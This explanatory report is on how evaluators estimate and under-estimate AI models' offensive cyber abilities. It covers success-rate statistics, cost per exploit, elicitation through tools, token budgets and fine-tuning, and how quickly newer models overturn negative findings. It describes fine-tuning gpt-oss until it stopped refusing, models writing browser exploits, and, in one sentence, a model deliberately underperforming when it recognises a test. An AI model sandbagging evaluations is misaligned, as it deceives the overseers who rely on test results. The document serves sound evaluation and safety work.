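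Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for this. If evaluators run a model N times on each of M tasks, the variance of its average score is

(τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the model's true success rate differs from task to task, and v is the average variance between runs of the same task. Increasing N shrinks only the second term. Even if evaluators knew the exact success rate on every task in the test, they would still be uncertain about the model's success rate on other tasks.

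For example, suppose a model's success rate varies across tasks of some kind, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An estimate of that mean from 1,000 runs on each of 10 tasks has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Testing the model once on each of 100 tasks takes a hundredth as many runs and reduces the standard error to 3 points.

When every run fails, evaluators can't estimate τ² or v from the results, since both would come out as zero. They can apply the rule of three to the tasks instead, as in the DeepMind example. Either way, they have to assume the tasks are independent draws from the population they care about. Evaluators usually choose tasks deliberately, and several may test nearly the same skill, so the effective number of independent tasks is often smaller than the number tested.

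### What a success would cost

A 1% success rate could be harmless if each attempt costs $10,000, but not if it costs $1. In *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025), Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, proposed reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones.

One of its challenges involved an incorrectly used cryptographic scheme. A leading model solved it in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, which works out to $224 per success. Another challenge required the model to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. The model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because even criminals with limited resources can afford $1,000.

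The cost per success depends on where evaluators stop each run. Suppose runs that cost $1 on average succeed 1% of the time, so a success costs $100. If the evaluators let the runs continue until they average $5, and 20% succeed, the cost per success falls to $25. At $20 per run and 25% success, it rises again to $80. Very short runs end before the model can finish, while in very long runs most of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong or that the model could never complete. Kassianik and colleagues observed the rise in cost with longer runs when they increased the spending limit for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per run. The model solved 86% of the challenges instead of 76%, but the cost per solved challenge increased by about 40%.

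An evaluator who stops runs too early or too late will overestimate what an attacker would have to pay.

The published costs per run are low. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. At $10 per run, 300 attempts at one task cost $3,000. An evaluator has to pay this for every task in the test, while an attacker pays it only for the task that matters to them. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

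If no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, but the rule of three gives a lower bound. After n failures the success rate is at most about 3/n, so a success should cost at least n/3 times the price of a run, which is a third of what the evaluators spent on the task. If they spent $10,000 on a few dozen runs or more, a success probably costs at least $3,300. Irregular recommends reporting the amount spent on every unsolved task, which would let readers do this calculation.

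However, Irregular also treats a task with no successes as probably beyond the model's ability, which seems too strong a conclusion when there were few runs. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 74% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

An attacker may spend less than the evaluator if they have a better agent, or more if they can't reproduce the evaluator's setup or face active defences. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars.

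Cost is most relevant to criminals who try many systems and don't mind failing on most of them. It matters less to a state attacking one particular network, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the route. Such an attacker may have only a few attempts, in which case the success rate per attempt is the better measure.

### Estimating successes too rare to observe

Running every task thousands of times is impractical, so researchers have tried to predict rare successes from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a chatbot would give a harmful answer to each of a set of requests, such as requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals, even where it almost always refused. They fitted a line to how the ten highest probabilities increased with the number of requests,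 then extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

Across the settings tested, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

This method is hard to use for hacking tests for several reasons. The ten highest values can vary a lot from sample to sample. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones, and did not study attackers who adapt. In most of their experiments, they could also calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which takes little compute. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to break into a network and can do it in many ways, so evaluators would have to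 estimate each probability by running the whole attempt repeatedly.

Kazdan and colleagues predict how many problems a model will solve after many attempts. They found that extending the observed curve works poorly, because the first few attempts mostly solve the easier problems, while later gains depend on the hardest ones. Instead, they estimate how success rates vary across problems and devote more of their runs to the hard ones. This was more accurate, but it requires some successes. If every run on every task fails, the best-fitting success rate is zero, and the method predicts that no number of attempts will succeed.

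Evaluators can learn more from a record with no successes by dividing a long task into milestones and starting the model at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini models failed ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, a model sent back to the start after every failure could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. That number falls to 10 if the model keeps its progress after a failure.

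Hacking is often closer to the second case, since an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails. Both figures also depend on three assumptions that evaluators can't check with the test itself: there is no other route to the goal, no hidden cause makes attempts succeed together, and the model does no better in a real attack than from the evaluators' prepared starting points.

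### How many runs and tasks a claim needs

For a claim about a single task, the evaluators only need to choose the number of runs. A claim about a whole class of tasks also requires them to decide what counts as being able to solve one. Suppose they choose a success rate of at least s per attempt. With r runs per task, the probability of at least one success on such a task is at least d = 1 − (1 − s)^r. If a share q of the tasks in the class are solvable in this sense, the chance that m randomly chosen tasks produce no success is at most (1 − qd)^m. The evaluators need enough tasks to bring this down to 5%.

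| Claim, at 95% confidence, if every run fails | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts at this task | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| The model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at this task | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| An attacker with 100 attempts at this task has less than a 5% chance | 1 | 5,841 | 5,841 |
| Fewer than 5% of tasks of this kind are ones the model solves at least 10% of the time | 91 | 10 | 910 |
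| Fewer than 5% of tasks of this kind are ones the model solves at least 1% of the time | 62 | 300 | 18,600 |

For the claims in the last two rows, evaluators can use fewer tasks if they run each one more often, but each claim needs at least 59 tasks. At $10 per run, testing the last claim would cost $186,000, and the claim would cover only one model, used in one way.

Evaluators should fix the number of runs before they start. If one run in 300 at a single task succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and they should report the higher bound. If they instead repeat the test until they get 300 failures in a row, the 1% bound no longer holds.

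## How much more the same model can do with better tools and larger budgets

Evaluators can't use 300 failed attempts with 2.5 million tokens each to set an upper limit on how often the same model would succeed with 50 million tokens or a debugger. An attacker can get more out of the same model by giving it better tools, letting it work for longer, making more attempts, telling it whether an answer was right, or training it further. To measure the elicitation gap, evaluators have to try the same things.

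### Better tools

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) is a set of security tests for language models. In some of them, the model reads the source code of a small, flawed program and has to find an input that triggers the flaw. No model did very well, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for software vulnerabilities at Google's Project Zero, thought Meta's setup made these tasks unrealistically difficult. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. They built an agent called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the running program with a debugger. The agent could take up to 16 steps per attempt and automatically checked whether an answer worked.

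The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, where 1.00 means full marks on every task. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Any input that crashes the program solves a memory corruption task.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
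| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, 1 attempt | not run | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (memory corruption with better crash detection) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, almost all of the improvement came from the agent. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they added. The improvement on memory corruption had several causes. Better crash detection alone doubled the score from 0.16 to 0.32, which means the original test had been missing successes. Some tasks also had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended, and when Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

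Weaker models gained much less from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.19 without it, probably because it struggled to use several tools in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, but adding one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability raised this to as much as 0.72. Without that sentence, an evaluator might have concluded that the model was too weak for the task.

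Glazunov and Brand did not think they had shown that the models were dangerous. Each exercise contained a single isolated program that certainly had a bug, while much of real security research is working out where to look. So Meta's broader conclusion about the models of early 2024 may still have been correct, even though its scores were far too low.

Elaborate tools aren't always necessary. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) tested simple agents on InterCode-CTF, 100 exercises from a practice site for high-school students. Kassianik and colleagues cite its results as evidence that prompts, tools and repeated attempts can substantially change how well a model appears to hack.

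### Longer attempts

Until recently, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its score on cyber tasks, because most models lost track of the task or got stuck. AISI and Irregular found that this was no longer true of models released around November 2025. Each tested older and newer models on a subset of its private tasks with far larger limits than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while the older ones gained less.

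Raising the budget from 10 million tokens, already four times AISI's standard, to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further point takes more tokens than the one before.

A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks first. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, and found that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. As a rough guide, a task that takes a person one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Token use varies a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

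Suppose one task needs 100,000 tokens and another needs 20 million. With a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, the model gets a full attempt at the first task but can never finish the second, however many times it tries. It will appear to have the skill for short tasks but not long ones, even if the token limit is the only obstacle.

AISI estimated time horizons at several token budgets, counting a run as a success only if the model finished within the budget. One recent model's 80% time horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. For the most advanced models, the same twentyfold increase in tokens made the horizon about seven times as long, raising it from roughly 2 hours to 14.

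The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a correction that evaluators worked out for last year's model will probably be too small for this year's. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test.

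### Many short attempts or one long one

An attacker with 50 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or ten attempts of 5 million. Ten attempts help if the model tends to commit to a bad idea early, because each one starts fresh. But if the task takes 30 million tokens, as AISI's range "The Last Ones" did, all ten will fail.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget, using five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, splitting raised the score only from 66% to 72%, and only when the total budget was between 5 and 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on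 TerminalBench when its budget was split. Breaking into a network is more like TerminalBench than an exam, so for recent models a few long attempts are probably more informative than many short ones. Evaluators should still try both, because none of the five benchmarks covers cybersecurity.

### Telling the model whether it succeeded

McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to success on the other three benchmarks, although on TerminalBench it reduced the number of submissions needed to achieve most of the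 gain from 14 to 5.

A hacker can usually tell from the target's response whether a password worked or a file opened. A test that gives the model one guess and no feedback may therefore be harder than the real task, so evaluators should allow resubmission wherever a real attacker could try again.

### Improving an agent for less than $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent without outside help. They used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and 90 of the InterCode-CTF exercises, keeping 36 for the final test. The original agent solved 58% of the 36 test exercises with a single attempt at each.

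The researchers tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps per attempt, having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign its own scaffold. With 8 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, the best of these raised the agent's performance from 58% to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

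Rewriting the prompt worked best. After each failed attempt, the model read what it had done, wrote itself new advice and tried again. It solved more tasks this way than with the same number of independent attempts, so the usual formula for repeated attempts, which assumes independence, underestimates an attacker who uses this method.

Wei and colleagues trained the model on only 33 successful runs from the practice exercises. After five passes through this data, it did better on exercises it hadn't seen. After ten passes, its first attempts at the practice exercises improved further, but its attempts became more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries. An evaluator who looked only at first attempts would have preferred the ten-pass model, even though it did worse over many attempts.

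The 40% figure compares a single attempt by the original agent with several attempts by the improved one, so part of the gain comes from trying again. Repeated attempts are realistic when an attacker can return to the same starting point, for example when examining a program on their own computer, but less realistic against a login page that locks the account after a few failures. In that case the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing power. The exercises were also easy, and a similar gain on professional tasks might require far more computing power.

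Even so, almost any attacker can spend more than $36, and the researchers excluded help from experts or stronger models. They also reviewed seven earlier evaluations, none of which had varied more than two of the five things this study varied.

### Further training by an attacker

Anyone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it, that is, continue its training on examples they choose. Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, and anyone who steals a model's parameters can fine-tune it too. If a finding that a model cannot hack is meant to cover attackers who could fine-tune it, testing only the released version is not enough.

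Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it tested what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for the desired results. The model's refusal rate dropped to nearly zero, and its general abilities were unaffected.

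For the cyber part, they trained gpt-oss to solve capture-the-flag tasks at high-school and university level, and some of unknown difficulty. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and held back a set of professional-level tasks and five simulated networks for the final evaluation. The fine-tuned model still did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in its own safety framework. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

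This is a much stronger kind of negative finding than one based on the released model alone, because few attackers could have trained the model better than its own developer. But the argument that gpt-oss was safe depended partly on o3 being safe, so if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it might have been wrong about both. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release. And since nobody can recall gpt-oss, attackers can combine it with any scaffold or training method invented after the 2025 test.

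Fine-tuning on examples also seemed to help Wei's model more than OpenAI's gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried fine-tuning on examples and changing the scaffold for cyber tasks, and found that neither helped much. They had not expected dramatic general improvements, because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning before release. An attacker may be able to improve a model more if its developer has done less of this training.

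### When extra budget does almost nothing

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two unnamed models, "Model E" and "Model F", on InterCode-CTF and the harder set Cybench. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate. Both models had stopped making much progress before 1 million tokens, and the testers concluded that Model E was using its tokens unproductively.

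So a model that hits its token limit does not necessarily need more tokens, and the only way to find out is to raise the limit. Still, the exercise is weak evidence about stronger models, because Model E solved only about a tenth of Cybench and doubling the limit is a small step compared with AISI's twentyfold increase.

The result for Model F is harder to interpret because the agent software included a tool for giving up, and Model F often used it long before its tokens ran out. Those runs don't show what the model could do with a larger budget. Wei and colleagues had removed a similar tool from their agent for this reason.

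Seah and colleagues also found that changing the prompt or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Model E's score on InterCode-CTF fell from about 68% to 62% and 63% with two prompts that had more structure. When the testers removed the Python tool, the models often ran Python from the command line instead. These were small changes to an agent that already worked, whereas Glazunov and Brand started with a model that had no tools. An evaluator who tries three prompts and sees no improvement has ruled out very few ways to build a better agent.

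Both models would have scored much higher if the testers had counted a task as solved after any successful attempt. Model E solved 39 of 79 InterCode-CTF tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model F did the same on 45. Extra tokens per attempt did little to raise the scores.

How much a larger budget helps also depends on the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million and gained only 0.3 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained ten points on hacking challenges when Kassianik and colleagues raised its spending limit, but less than one point on defensive investigations when they doubled the limit again. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, offensive tasks are among those where a test with a small budget is most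 likely to underestimate a model's ability. Because the gains are so uneven, the sevenfold increase in AISI's tests is not a reliable estimate for a different model or test.

### When to stop raising the budget

Evaluators should plot the success rate against the budget and keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. McFadyen and colleagues give a simple test for this. If y(B) is the success rate in percentage points at the largest budget B, the remaining rate of growth is

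g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope g is the gain in success rate from the last doubling of the token budget, expressed in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1. For example, if the success rate rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 61% at 50 million, g is about 3.3, so the curve still counts as rising.

By this standard, all ten models examined on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could do. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further.

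The standard is quite strict. The capture-the-flag test had 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs per model, so one extra success adds 0.28 percentage points to the success rate. g stays below 1 only if at most one run succeeds in the second half of the budget. In a smaller test, a curve can look flat by chance. For example, if 30 runs are still going at half the budget and none of them succeeds later, the true success rate among such runs could still be up to about 10%, by the rule of three.

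If a model never succeeds on a test, its success curve is flat at zero. This could mean that the model can't do the task or that even the largest budget was too small. Evaluators can often tell which by plotting partial progress, such as the number of steps completed on a cyber range, against budget. If the model gets further each time the budget doubles, it may just need a larger budget.

A flat curve also applies only to the scaffold that was tested. A timeout, a step limit or poor memory can stop progress just as a lack of skill can. So once the curve flattens, evaluators should read the failed runs, fix whatever stopped the model, and raise the budget again with a different scaffold, preferably one built by another team. They should include runs in which the model revises its approach after each failure. If the claim covers attackers who could fine-tune the model, evaluators should fine-tune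 it too and repeat the test. A model might also deliberately perform badly when it recognises a test, and evaluators would have to check for that separately.

Evaluators can stop improving the tools and raising the budget when neither change raises the result noticeably, or when the cost exceeds what the attacker in the claim could spend. A result that is still rising at $5,000 per attempt doesn't undermine a claim about a novice with $1,000. But evaluators who stop because of cost should recheck the claim when token prices fall.

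### Stating the remaining gap as a factor

Success rates are a poor measure of the gap. Naptime raised one score from 0.05 to 1.00, a factor of 20, and another from 0.24 to 0.76, a factor of about 3. The first factor is larger mostly because its starting score was so low, and if the starting score is zero, there is no factor. Time horizons don't have a maximum, so ratios between them are easier to compare, and a user who knows the doubling time can convert those ratios into months.

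The multiplier of 7 therefore applies to AISI's 2-hour result for the most advanced models, but not to the 14-hour result, which already includes that increase. Even the 14-hour result understates what the models can do with a larger budget, because their performance was still rising at 50 million tokens.

One way to estimate the remaining gain is to extend the curve to the largest budget the attacker could afford. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.3 doublings, and each one multiplied the horizon by about 1.57 on average. A budget of 200 million tokens would be two more doublings, which would multiply the horizon by 1.57², or about 2.5, and bring it to about 34 hours. At the prices AISI paid for its 50-million-token runs, an attempt with that budget would cost at most a few hundred dollars. The curve might flatten before then, which would make 34 hours too high, but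 assuming no further gain would be harder to justify because AISI has already seen the latest models score higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

Evaluators can't simply multiply together the factors for different improvements. A better scaffold may help mainly by wasting fewer tokens, in which case it would add little at a very large budget. It may also add more at a large budget, because a model without a good way to summarise its earlier work may be unable to use that budget at all. It is safer to measure the improvements in combination. If evaluators can't do this, they should report each factor separately, with the scaffold and budget at which they measured it, and list the improvements they didn't try.

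## How quickly new models make the finding out of date

Better elicitation corrects the estimate for the model that evaluators tested, but they can't use it to predict what the next model will do. In 2026, new models overturned some negative findings within weeks. In the best-documented case, Anthropic tested whether successive Claude models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser.

### From 2 exploits to 181

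In early 2026, Anthropic worked with Mozilla to look for flaws in Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla classed 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found, and counted an exploit only if it could read and write a file on the target machine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in computing charges.

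Anthropic concluded in March that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. It also warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long and urged developers to use the time to secure their software.

Even for Opus 4.6, the finding was less reassuring than "two in several hundred" suggests, because $4,000 for two exploits is $2,000 each, which many criminals could afford. However, these exploits would not have worked on an ordinary copy of Firefox. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for the test, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after exploiting a flaw.

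A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on the same experiment with Anthropic's next model. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a step towards an exploit. The paper covers about a month of work with the model, so Anthropic was probably already testing it around the time it published the March result. Anyone who relies on a finding about a released model should allow for the developer having a better one in-house.

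Some press reports credit Opus 4.6 with about 15% on this test, which seems to contradict two successes in several hundred attempts. The discrepancy comes from the way Anthropic scored a later, formal version. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests), each model made five attempts from each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in total. It received full marks for running its own code on the target, half marks for partial control, and nothing otherwise. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card, gives the percentages from its chart, which correspond to these numbers of attempts:

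| Model | Full exploit | Partial control only | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0 | 11 (4.4%) | 239 (95.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.8%) | 36 (14.4%) | 212 (84.8%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 (72.4%) | 29 (11.6%) | 40 (16.0%) |

Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control in 15% of attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 84%, not 72%. Full exploits increased about 90-fold between the two models, while attempts with at least partial control increased 5.5-fold.

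If the 250 attempts were independent, two successes would put the 95% upper bound on Opus 4.6's success rate at about 2.5%. That bound may well have been correct for Opus 4.6, but the next model's rate was almost thirty times higher.

Anthropic found, though, that almost all of the 181 Firefox exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from, so the attempts were not really independent. A model that learned to exploit one of these bugs reliably could succeed from almost any starting point, and that one skill could raise its score from near zero to most of the maximum.

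Anthropic therefore repeated the test without the two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In all, it could use four distinct bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. This is a large improvement, but it looks much less dramatic than the increase from 2 exploits to 181.

The April test also left out the sandbox, so neither count measures how often a model could take over a computer through an ordinary copy of Firefox. But Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview separately combined four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. One case doesn't give a success rate, and outsiders could check very little of this work in April because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Still, the missing sandbox was a much weaker reason for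 reassurance in April than it had been in March.

### The same two models on other tests

Anthropic also regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that looks for crashes in widely used software. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where the attacker fully controls what the program does next.

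Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Low-tier crashes slightly more than doubled, while crashes at tier 5 rose from zero to ten. An evaluator who had counted only tier 5 would have seen Opus 4.6 fail around 7,000 times, with no sign that a change was close.

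The difference between the two models looked smaller in other tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 in independent testing by the security company XBOW.

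Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its new hacking abilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the next general-purpose model may be enough to make a finding out of date, so defenders can't expect a model built for hacking to appear first as a warning.

### How AISI estimates a doubling time

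AISI tracks the time horizons of the best models over a longer period because two models from one developer can't show how fast the field is progressing.

It first assigns each of its short, self-contained cyber tasks the time a human expert would need. It then runs each model on the tasks and uses the success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Finally, it fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that led the field at each date:

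H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. If the horizon grows from 15 minutes to an hour in ten months, it has doubled twice, so D is five months. Fitting the curve to several models makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them.

In November 2025, AISI estimated D at eight months, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published that December, gives the same figure. By February 2026, AISI had reduced its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the new one. Someone who needed the horizon to stay below eight times its current length would have expected it to do so for 24 months under the November estimate,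 but only 14 months under the February one.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above what either trend predicted. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI's estimates for these models depend heavily on a few tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Few of the six have human timings, so most of their lengths are expert judgements. If experts would need five hours for a task listed at ten, the estimated horizon of a model that solves it is too high. A larger set might include long tasks that are harder or easier for models than these six.

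The trend before Mythos Preview also rests on a small number of models. AISI left each one out in turn to check whether any single model strongly affected the result, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check wouldn't detect an error that affects every model, such as a wrong estimate of how long the hardest tasks take.

Estimates from other data are similar. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software tasks, and AISI calculates from METR's results that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study of hacking ability by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and measured horizons at 50% success. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. It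 therefore helps to check which years a doubling time covers, because an average over many years can hide a recent acceleration.

These figures also depend on the token budget, and AISI found a steeper trend when it allowed more tokens.

AISI's list of blog posts in late November 2026 included no update to the May article on doubling times. The Jakarta Post reports that at the start of December, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and said there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian account of the announcement, AISI had revised its forecasts upwards throughout the year and progress had still exceeded them. A doubling time of 4.7 months may therefore be too long for forecasts made at the end of 2026.

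### What each model did on the cyber ranges

AISI has too few cyber ranges to calculate doubling times from them, but the ranges do show which models could complete a long attack.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate network) | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
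| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, earlier version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The increase from 3 to 6 successful runs on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely.

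Cooling Tower is another example of a negative finding that didn't last. In April, Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos Preview had failed an external tester's simulation of an industrial environment, and treated the failure as a limit on how much the model had improved. Anthropic didn't name the simulation, but the description fits Cooling Tower. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower.

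According to Engadget, AISI chief executive Henry de Zoete told the Guardian after the Zero Energy results that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### Why steady improvement can look like a jump

A model completes a range only if it gets through every step, so small improvements on each step multiply. If an attack has 32 steps, as "The Last Ones" does, and the model has the same independent chance p of completing each one, its chance of completing the whole attack is p³².

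A model that is 90% reliable per step completes the attack about 3% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable completes it about 52% of the time. In ten attempts with each, an evaluator would probably record no completions for the first model and about five for the second.

The table shows what happens if the failure rate per step halves with each new model, which is steady progress by most standards.

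| Failure rate per step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of at least one completion in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 5% | 19% | 15.3 | 88% |
| 2.5% | 44% | 21.7 | 99.7% |
| 1.25% | 67% | 26.2 | over 99.9% |

The completion rate stays near zero for the first two models and then rises quickly. The average number of steps rises much more evenly, so it would have shown the progress from the start. Under these simple assumptions, Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 completions in 10 would require its reliability per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

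The steps in a real attack are neither equally hard nor independent, which can make a jump in completions easier or harder to explain. If 31 steps are trivial and one is very hard, the model's chance of completing the attack is its chance of getting through the hard step. A sudden rise in completions then means a sudden rise in the skill that step requires, not small gains multiplied across many steps. Steps can also fail together, for example when the model misunderstands the network at the start of a run and does worse at every later step.

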